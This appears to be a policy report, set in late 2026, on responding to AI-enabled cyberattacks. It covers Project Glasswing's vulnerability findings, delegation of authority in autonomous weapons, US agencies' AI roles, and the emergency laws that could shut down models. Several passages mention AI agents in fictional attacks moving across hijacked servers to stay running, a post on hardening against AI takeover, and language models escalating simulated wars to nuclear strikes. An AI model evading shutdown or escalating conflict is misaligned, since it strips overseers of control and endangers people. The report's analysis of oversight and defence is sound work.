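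The UK's AI Security Institute calls open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute also recognises their benefits, including that no provider can change or withdraw the models. A hospital that had built its network defences on an open-weight model would not have lost them on 12 June, as Anthropic's customers did.

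Cloud companies can still shut down any copies they host, if they can find them. Otherwise, defenders have to protect the targets. They can use the basic measures in the NSA's guide to harden their systems and patch flaws, and they can use AI to find flaws and detect attacks. At one bank, a restricted Anthropic model helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

AI is making patching more urgent. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update that contains them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 experiment in which the research group used GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. If a software maker publishes a fix but takes weeks to deliver it to users, attackers may be able to use it to build an attack in the meantime.

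Developers can still give defenders time to prepare by letting them use a powerful closed model before open-weight models catch up. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. It had previously measured a gap of six to ten months, so the time available to defenders seems to be shrinking.

### What defenders gained from Project Glasswing

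Anthropic tried this approach in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release, so it gave the model to about 50 organisations to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 more organisations in June.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Sceptics had suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities. The estimate combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

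Defenders mainly wanted help finding flaws, and the gain there was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. At curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, earlier AI tools had already done most of the flaw-finding, and Mythos Preview initially found a single minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantages were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws mattered.

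Organisations with their own engineers used the head start to fix many flaws. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Companies that used a weaker public model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, did much worse. By May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and its public ledger marked 217 as fixed. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a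 more recent count of 629 confirmed patches out of 5,087 flaws. Anthropic's figures have disagreed before, and it thinks it misses some fixes that projects make quietly. Still, the latest count works out to about 80 patches a month over just under eight months. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 flaws would take more than four and a half years, even if no new ones were found.

Many of the unfixed flaws may be unimportant. curl's lead maintainer later checked 34 further reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude called 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, later reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that attackers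 were known to have used only two of 442 catalogued flaws. These figures cast doubt on the model's ability to rank flaws, though it may still be better than its predecessors.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic has asked outsiders to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but that doesn't explain why its totals don't agree.

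The head start is probably nearly over. In mid-October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, so the best open-weight models roughly matched closed models from around the time Mythos Preview appeared. Mythos was unusually strong for its date, so its lead may last a little longer.

Anthropic has since widened access again, and *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts still see repair as the bottleneck. The restricted release gave defenders several more months, but this mostly helped organisations that could afford engineers to use that time. A government that wants to support a similar programme should pay people to check and repair open-source code before paying for more searching for bugs.

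### Stopping the source or surviving without the systems

A government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on stopping attacks at their source and how much on operating without the systems they disable. Stopping an attack at its source can cost very little, since one call to a developer might protect all eleven fictional utilities. But measures at the source tend to fail together, because responders have nobody to call if the attacker runs an open-weight model on unidentified machines. A pump that staff can run by hand keeps working even then.

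Several writers have therefore argued for resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that it should be a core part of national AI strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favours investing in resilience and in countering adversaries' AI over restricting the pace of AI progress. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* acknowledges that strong defences would be hard to build, but adds that any capable of stopping a superintelligent AI would also stop rogue states, criminals and misused open models.

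Resilience costs more, because every town needs some of it. Franco points out that the United States usually sends help from unaffected regions to the one in trouble, which may not be possible if an AI-enabled attack causes crises in many places at once. He proposes local stocks of food, water, fuel and medicine, training for volunteers, and hospitals that can treat mass casualties even when their computers are impaired. Sweden and Taiwan already have comprehensive civil defence programmes. According to Gruetzemacher, researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but no state has acted on their findings.

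Investment in resilience also makes it easier to stop an attack. In the earlier example, closing the data centres cost $1 billion and made sense only if it was more likely than not to work. If hospitals, shops and utilities could manage for a few days without those data centres, the closure might cost $200 million. The expected saving, in billions of dollars, would then be 2*p* − 0.2, and officials could justify the closure if its chance of success were just over 10%. They could act earlier and on weaker evidence, as they need to when agents move faster than investigators.

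Most new public money should therefore go to fallbacks for water, power, food and medical care. Developers and cloud companies already have commercial reasons to pay for monitoring and account controls. From government, they mainly need a contact who answers at night and a routine that both sides have practised. Espionage is an exception because no fallback can recover a stolen secret, so governments still depend on patching, hardening systems and closing accounts to stop spies.

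## How can armed forces plan for threats that move faster than human decisions?

Before an armed force fires on something, its people normally identify the threat, check that the law and their orders allow a response, and get a commander's approval. These steps can take longer than a fast attack. Commanders can reduce this delay by deciding in advance to let junior staff or software approve a response. But software with that authority may respond when a commander would have held back, and so start or widen a conflict that nobody chose.

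Suppose a military base detects 20 drones three kilometres away, flying towards it at 30 metres a second, so they will arrive in 100 seconds. The base's response times below are invented.

| Time after detection | The drones | The base |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 3 km away | Radar software sounds an alert |
| 20 seconds | 2.4 km away | An operator confirms that they are drones, not birds |
| 100 seconds | They reach the base | The duty officer is still trying to reach the commander |
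| 10 minutes | The attack is over | The commander asks a lawyer whether the base may jam radio signals near a town |
| 40 minutes | | The lawyer agrees and the commander approves |
| Days or weeks | | Investigators establish who sent the drones |

Now suppose the operator needs no one else's permission to fire but must approve each shot, which takes ten seconds. With 80 seconds left after confirming the threat, she can stop at most eight of the 20 drones. If she were allowed to approve the whole group at once, she could stop all 20, provided the interceptors keep up. But she would have no time to notice if one of the 20 was a news crew's camera drone.

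AI agents in a military network may need minutes or hours instead of seconds, but that is still far less than the 20 days the SolarWinds coordination group took to point to Russia.

Not every response needs every step. The base can shoot down a drone without knowing who sent it, but a government needs to know before it retaliates, as players found in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Planners can therefore settle the legal questions and approvals for close defence beforehand, and leave identifying the attacker until afterwards.

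### How delegated authority can go wrong

Human supervision is a weak safeguard if the supervisor sees only what the software shows. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The battery's crew could have overruled it, but they had little time and no better information.

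The two rival navies with automated drone defences face a different danger, because each system can trigger the other even when both work properly. Governments may also be less forgiving of a machine's mistake than of a person's. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved.

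At Chivvis and Kavanagh's 2024 workshop, experts who discussed a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan couldn't tell whether a person or an AI system had chosen China's moves. The researchers think officials would tend to assume that an AI system's owners intended any aggressive move it made, even if the move was a malfunction. The AI in the workshop was imaginary, but the finding is about how people interpret machines, so it is less outdated than a test of a particular model would be.

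An enemy could also deliberately provoke a mistake. In a June letter about the Pentagon's rules, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. One such incident could lead an ally to restrict or withdraw American access to its bases or airspace.

### What does the US directive on autonomous weapons allow?

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The latest public version still appears to be that of 25 January 2023, though the Pentagon may have finished the update without publishing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense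 Primer* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, so lawmakers may know about changes that the public doesn't.

The directive distinguishes three types of weapon by what a person does.

| Type | The person's role | In the drone raid |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("human in the loop") | Selects each target or a specific group of targets | The operator approves one drone, or the whole group |
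| Operator-supervised ("human on the loop") | Watches and can stop the weapon | The software fires unless the operator stops it |
| Autonomous ("human out of the loop") | Switches the weapon on | The software chooses targets and fires without further approval |

Whichever type they build, designers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but doesn't have to control it by hand. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that "appropriate" has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation.

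A US Defense Department directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if they target equipment and not people. A base could therefore let its software fire at attacking drones while an operator supervises.

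Both navies in the strait could use the same exemption if they followed American rules. The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and a weapon must stop or request instructions if it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. These requirements are useful limits on one side's weapon, but they help less if two opposing weapons are each behaving as their commanders intended.

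Approval can also go out of date. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the commander's approval to attack the formation still covers each tank, or who is responsible if the swarm attacks something else. Armed forces that approve actions in advance will face this problem often, so each approval should specify an expiry time as well as a target.

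Software that recommends targets may need its own rules. A commander who approves an AI-generated list of 50 targets in a minute is still making the decision, but probably without considering it carefully. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee wants the directive to cover mission planning. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

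The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more precise rules in its draft defence bill of June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record why it selected each target. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near-misses. However, the office that would check whether systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut, so the committee may be giving it more work than it can do.

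### Nuclear weapons and cyber operations

The firmest commitments to human decision-making concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, and not AI, should control that decision. These are political promises, with no system for checking that states keep them.

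America's written policy has also become less clear. The Biden administration's rules for national security agencies barred them from using AI to remove people from critical nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's memorandum on AI "and associated guidance", which appears to include those rules. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a classified annex. One written prohibition has therefore probably gone, though this doesn't mean that the United States has given a computer any power to launch. The Senate committee's draft would put a stronger prohibition into law by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would not cover AI that helps choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit in a separate bill.

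Cyber operations have looser rules on autonomy because Directive 3000.09 excludes them. American military doctrine instead separates defensive measures inside the military's own networks from "response actions" in other people's networks, which need additional orders. It would be sensible to limit automation in the same way, because some staff lose a few hours' work if software wrongly isolates a military computer, but a mistaken attack on a foreign server that an intruder has hijacked may harm a hospital in a neutral country.

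The armed forces will also need their own means of stopping an AI system. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system their missions depend on. Anthropic's customers lost a tool in June, and this requirement protects soldiers from a similar loss in combat. But it also means the developer can't shut the system down for them, as it can to help civilian responders.

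### Drone defence and the Army's AI exercise

Recent Pentagon policy mostly aims to remove delays. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 28 September memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat slow approval of counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. He wants tested software approved in days or weeks instead of months. Commanders can also use a shared collection of safety assessments, so each base doesn't have to repeat the same analysis.

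Under a revised memo of 5 November, officials should record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). This corrects a real imbalance, because nobody used to record the harm caused by waiting for permission, but it could create the opposite one. An official who refuses a jammer because it might interfere with a nearby airport should now record the refusal, while one who approves it may not have to record anything. The Senate committee's proposed register of failures and near-misses would record what goes wrong after approvals.

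These memos speed up decisions that people make weeks before an attack, but they don't settle what the operator or her software may do in the 100 seconds. That is a matter for doctrine, and the new Autonomous Warfare Command may eventually write some of it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have an initial capability by 1 October. The command is meant to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, but it still needs full authorisation from Congress.

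On 27 April 2026, the U.S. Army brought 14 senior cyber-security executives to the Pentagon for a half-day table-top exercise, according to its *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). They came from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond.

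The organisers asked the executives which existing AI tools could help, and how to protect networks that the Army has modernised unevenly. The Army planned to start trying promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said afterwards that commanders have to distinguish between human speed, machine speed and organisational speed. The distinction matters because a faster tool doesn't help much if its user has to wait two days for permission.

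The exercise was better suited to finding tools than to deciding how much authority to give them. People whose companies sell AI defences will see opportunities to use them. They are less qualified to judge whether software should be able to disconnect an Army supply network during a war, because that depends on what the troops it supplies need.

AI could even slow senior officials down. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered their experts a hypothetical AI adviser, the experts first wanted to know how it had reached its recommendations and then compared them with the views of people in the room. These checks are reasonable, but they mean a government can't assume it will decide faster just because its analysis arrives sooner. Officials who have used a tool in training should need less time to question it in a crisis.

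### What can armed forces learn from stock-market halts?

American stock exchanges already use an automatic pause that people approved beforehand. They adopted market-wide halts, or circuit-breakers, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones lost almost 23% in a day. The present rules compare the S&P 500 with its previous day's close. The last column shows the trigger levels after a close of 5,000.

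| Fall from the previous close | What happens | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | 4,650 |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes | 4,350 |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | 4,000 |

The first two halts don't apply after 3.25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule stopped trading on four days. The halts were automatic, so they didn't depend on a frightened official's decision, and traders knew how long each one would last.

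Very short pauses can work too. On 6 May 2010, share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to each other. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide halts, but software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Regulators lowered the market-wide triggers after the crash.

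Badly chosen triggers can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. Trading closed early on two of the first four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the next halt. The authorities suspended the system within a week. A military threshold could similarly lead an enemy to rush its attack if it knew that it had only a few minutes before the defences changed mode.

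The comparison with war has other limits. An exchange can stop every trader at once, but a navy can stop only its own weapons. If it stopped defending itself for 15 minutes, its opponent could use the time to win. A sunk ship also can't recover the way prices can. And while all traders see the same index, each navy sees only what its own sensors show.

A navy can still pause part of its response. It could keep shooting down drones that come close to its ships, but wait 15 minutes and require a human decision before attacking the ship that launched them. A simple model suggests that such a pause helps even if the other side never pauses. Suppose one navy's system attacks by mistake. Let *r* be the probability that the other navy strikes back after each attack, and *m* the probability that the first navy answers each strike. The expected number of further strikes is *r*(1 + *m*)/(1 − *rm*).

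If both probabilities are 0.9, the mistake leads to nine further strikes on average. If the navy that suffered the mistake introduces a pause that reduces *r* to 0.2, the average falls to about 0.5. If the navy that made the mistake introduces it instead, reducing *m* to 0.2, the average is about 1.3. The model assumes that neither side becomes angrier as the fighting continues, so it probably understates the danger of a long exchange, which is another reason to stop the exchange early.

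### Which decisions should wait for a person?

Those who want faster delegation argue that slow defenders lose. Hegseth wrote that the military would not delay protection against drones because of "self-imposed restrictions", and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said at the April exercise that an army that fails to combine data, AI and human judgment will be outpaced. They are right about the base with 100 seconds, because requiring a senior officer to approve each shot would let most of the drones through.

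Others want people to make the important decisions because machines may misread a crisis. War games offer only limited evidence on this. In tests published in 2024, language models often escalated simulated conflicts, sometimes to nuclear strikes, but those models are now obsolete. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a different kind of game, which the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives played their own countries against an AI system playing Russia, in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard.

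The AI kept its pressure below open war. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on crude oil exports and staged video footage. It never made a direct nuclear threat. Experts on Russia thought it was more logical and measured than the Kremlin. But the organisers had instructed the AI to treat escalation as a drawback, so its caution doesn't show that AI systems are naturally restrained. They also used ChatGPT 4.0, which is several generations behind today's models.

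Some of the human players in the game said that the AI's quick responses put them under constant pressure and made them keep reassessing the risks. The game covered about a day of crisis in five turns, so the players still had time to talk. In a faster crisis, officials who insist on making every decision themselves could end up approving whatever option is ready first, which would defeat the purpose of involving them.

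A third proposal is to build delay into the weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window before an autonomous system uses lethal force. The right length depends heavily on the action. A 60-second window for shooting down drones would use up most of the time the base has to respond, but waiting a day before retaliating against another country might do very little harm.

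Choosing between waiting for a commander and letting software act at once means comparing two mistakes. If the commander waits and the attack is real, the loss is *L*. If the software acts at once and the alarm is false, the harm is *H*. Acting at once is better when the probability of a real attack is above *H*/(*H* + *L*). For an uncrewed drone near a crowded barracks, *L* might be 99 and *H* only 1, so the software should fire if there is more than a 1% chance that the drone is hostile. For a strike on a foreign ship, *L* might be 10 and *H* 990, because a mistaken attack could start a war. Acting at once would then require a probability above 99%, so a person should take the time to check.

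This supports each of the three positions, but for different actions. Software can immediately intercept uncrewed weapons and isolate the military's own computers. A person with information from a second source, which the Patriot crew lacked in 2003, should decide whether to fire on anything that might be a crewed aircraft. Attacks on another country's territory, ships or networks should wait until someone senior has approved them and, if there is a hotline, until the other side has been called.

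A force can wait before responding only if it can survive the first attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves a president a few minutes to decide, so several nuclear powers have for decades kept submarines hidden at sea that could still retaliate days later. Their leaders don't have to launch on a warning that may be false. Spare ammunition, dispersed aircraft and networks that staff can run by hand would give commanders the same freedom to wait when drones or AI agents attack.

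## Who is in charge, and under what legal powers?

Civilian officials dealing with AI agents in a water system would find it harder to know whom to call than a drone operator who needs permission to fire. Half a dozen federal bodies work on AI security, and the one closest to the president has no legal powers of its own.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026. He did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) names three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Vice President Vance and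 the defence and treasury secretaries also serve. The group answers to the president and his chief of staff, so it should easily get their attention in a crisis.

Under the charter, members are to plan how the country should respond to threats that AI makes possible. They are also to prevent overregulation and regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to benefit themselves. Riley reports that the group will recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. This should produce results sooner than waiting for Congress. But the planners might find that no agency has the power to make a reluctant cloud company close a server.

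When members adopted the charter on 15 October, they commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Gold lists its three subjects as cyber-security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The force does not appear to have published any proposals since, apart from a reported request in November that agencies limit companies' liability. Its 120 days run until February, so it isn't late, but officials would have to rely on older plans until then.

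The force also has to put the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence into practice. President Trump announced this voluntary agreement after meeting the heads of AI companies in late September, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a form of self-policing. At the launch, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Stan reports that Trump has called the accord "morally binding" and that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on it.

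According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the accord includes six developers, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers. That body can fine brokers or bar them from the industry because federal law requires most of them to join. An AI body with voluntary membership could do little more than expel a company, which would then be free of its rules.

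### What the agencies do

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, assesses the safety of new AI models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

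Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but gave a statement that mentioned the Super Intelligence Force and the science advisers' report.

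The claim rests on two anonymous sources, and neither is reported to have said that anyone changed a finding. But the centre publishes nothing, so outsiders can't check. A direct line to the White House could speed up a warning in an emergency, though a utility asked to disconnect its control network might reasonably wonder whether the warning was the engineers' own view.

NSA has a larger role in testing. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center* reports that NSA runs classified tests to decide which models the arrangement covers. NSA's AI Security Center, which opened in 2023, also helps protect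 the AI systems used by national security agencies and defence companies. NSA generally keeps its staffing secret, so outsiders can't judge how large a crisis the centre could handle.

The same order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and decides which patches should come first. The Treasury consults NSA and CISA on this work. CISA, which would help victims in an emergency, has only an acting director and is still recovering from last year's staff cuts.

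The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in early November. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement that involves AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force. That link could make companies less candid, because a developer that tells the White House about a dangerous mistake may worry that the information will quickly reach prosecutors.

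### Who would lead in a severe incident?

The 2016 cyber directive still formally assigns each agency's role. If AI agents stopped a city's pumps, the FBI would investigate, CISA would help the utilities, Clayton's office would supply intelligence and the National Security Council would settle policy. Nothing made public about the Super Intelligence Force changes those roles.

In practice, the president would probably turn to Clayton, who is both his intelligence chief and his AI chief. Those jobs can conflict. As head of intelligence, Clayton would have to judge whether China, a criminal gang or a careless company was behind the attack, without favouring any policy. But he would also be promoting a response as chair of the force, and the right response depends on that judgment.

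Several decisions during an incident could plausibly fall to more than one agency. The clashes in this table follow from the agencies' roles, but none has yet occurred in a public emergency.

| Decision | Who has a claim to it | How they could clash |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the model? | NSA, CAISSI | NSA's tests are classified, so utilities may never see the results |
| Who takes the developer's first call? | The force's planned reporting system, CISA, the FBI | Each may assume that another has warned the victims |
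| Should a hijacked server close at once? | CISA, the FBI | Closing it protects victims but may destroy evidence |
| Should the developer withdraw the model? | Commerce, CISA, NSA | Defenders may be using the same model |

The National Security Council can settle such disputes, but each one takes time. The force could assign all four decisions in advance on a single page, without new legislation. Those assignments would be a good test of whether the February report contains a response plan or only describes the risks.

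A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. A stopgap measure keeps that protection in force only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. If it lapses, a water company's lawyers may want to read a report before the company sends it to CISA, which could delay the warning past the hours when it would be most useful to the next utility.

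### The order that took two models offline

The government apparently relied on trade law when it made Anthropic withdraw its two best models. The Commerce Department's letter arrived on 12 June, and both models were offline within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which can impose an export licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

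Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. A company that sends a copy of a model's parameters abroad is exporting technology. But a customer in Paris who queries a model in Virginia receives only an answer, and export law has not traditionally covered such remote services. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the law already applied.

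Export law is also poorly suited to control incidents. A ban on foreign users would not have affected an agent that American staff were running on American servers. The order worked in June largely because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality and had to cut off everyone.

### What could a president do under emergency laws?

Five other laws often come up in discussions of emergencies. The table compares how each might affect an AI developer. Courts have tested hardly any of these uses, so most of the entries are interpretations rather than settled law.

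| Law | When it applies | Could it stop a model? | Could it obtain information? | Could it cut off computing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | The president declares an emergency | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency with a largely foreign source | For foreign users or owners | Yes, about foreign dealings | For foreign customers |
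| Defense Production Act | National defence needs it | Doubtful | Probably | Possibly, by reallocating it |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or threat of war; for radio, other emergencies too | Only by closing its connections | No | Network links, but perhaps not data centres |
| Stafford Act | A disaster or emergency, usually at a governor's request | No | No | No |

The National Emergencies Act mostly lets the president use powers in other statutes, and he has to name the ones he intends to use. Declaring an emergency might therefore do nothing by itself to stop AI agents.

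The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is stronger, but its central condition, as quoted by the Cato Institute, is a threat with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president could bar cloud companies from serving a foreign gang that had rented American servers for its agents, but the condition would probably not be met if an American company had simply lost track of its agents. Officials in the fictional attack on the utilities didn't know for days which of these had happened. The Cato Institute expected judges to be very reluctant to question a president's view of how serious a threat is. Courts can still limit his response, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

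The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, has both ordinary and doubtful uses, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The government regularly uses the act to get ahead of other customers for products that a company already sells. In the fictional attack, the government could use it to make a security firm's engineers help the water utilities before the firm's other customers. The act also lets a president "allocate materials, services, and facilities". Officials could argue that this includes taking computing power away from a developer, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s.

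It is less clear that the act could force a company to make something new, such as a retrained model. Rozenshtein expects a developer that received a legally doubtful order to comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and to ask a court to suspend the order. A court can sometimes do that within days.

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of very large models disclose details of their training and safety tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). His order is no longer in force, but a president could issue a similar one. The act was due to expire in September 2026. Congress has presumably extended it, since EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that President Trump invoked it on 22 October to expand petroleum capacity.

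Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an internet off switch. It lets a president close or take over "any facility or station for wire communication" if he proclaims that there is a war or a threat of war. For radio, a disaster or other national emergency is enough. He can also tell phone companies which traffic to carry first. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) stresses that he can do all this without asking Congress. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls the section "little used and largely forgotten". Congress wrote it with telegraph offices and radio stations in mind, so it is unclear whether a data centre counts as a facility for wire communication.

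The Stafford Act funds federal help to states, such as water tankers and generators, but it can't compel a developer to do anything. It might be the most useful of the five laws for residents of a city without water.

Ordinary criminal law may do more to stop AI agents than any of them. In April 2021 a court let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers without first asking the owners. The hijacked office computers in the fictional attack pose much the same problem. A warrant requires a judge's approval and a description of the machines, which limits abuse but slows the response if agents keep moving to new ones.

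### Should Congress create new emergency powers?

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that existing laws could achieve some of the aims of AI oversight, but that a robust system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation. Licensing is a bigger task than stopping one attack, but a similar legal gap would cause problems in a crisis. If a cloud company hesitated to shut down a paying customer's servers, government lawyers would have to choose which statute to use, and the right one might depend on who was responsible for the attack.

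Several people want to settle this beforehand. Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government intends to switch models on and off, Congress needs to set standards and a process. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block models with unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. In November a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns if a catastrophe is imminent. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the governor-elect plans to work on the report's recommendations with the legislature from January. They think states may be the best hope for fast action, and that relying on a "capricious" executive would be unwise.

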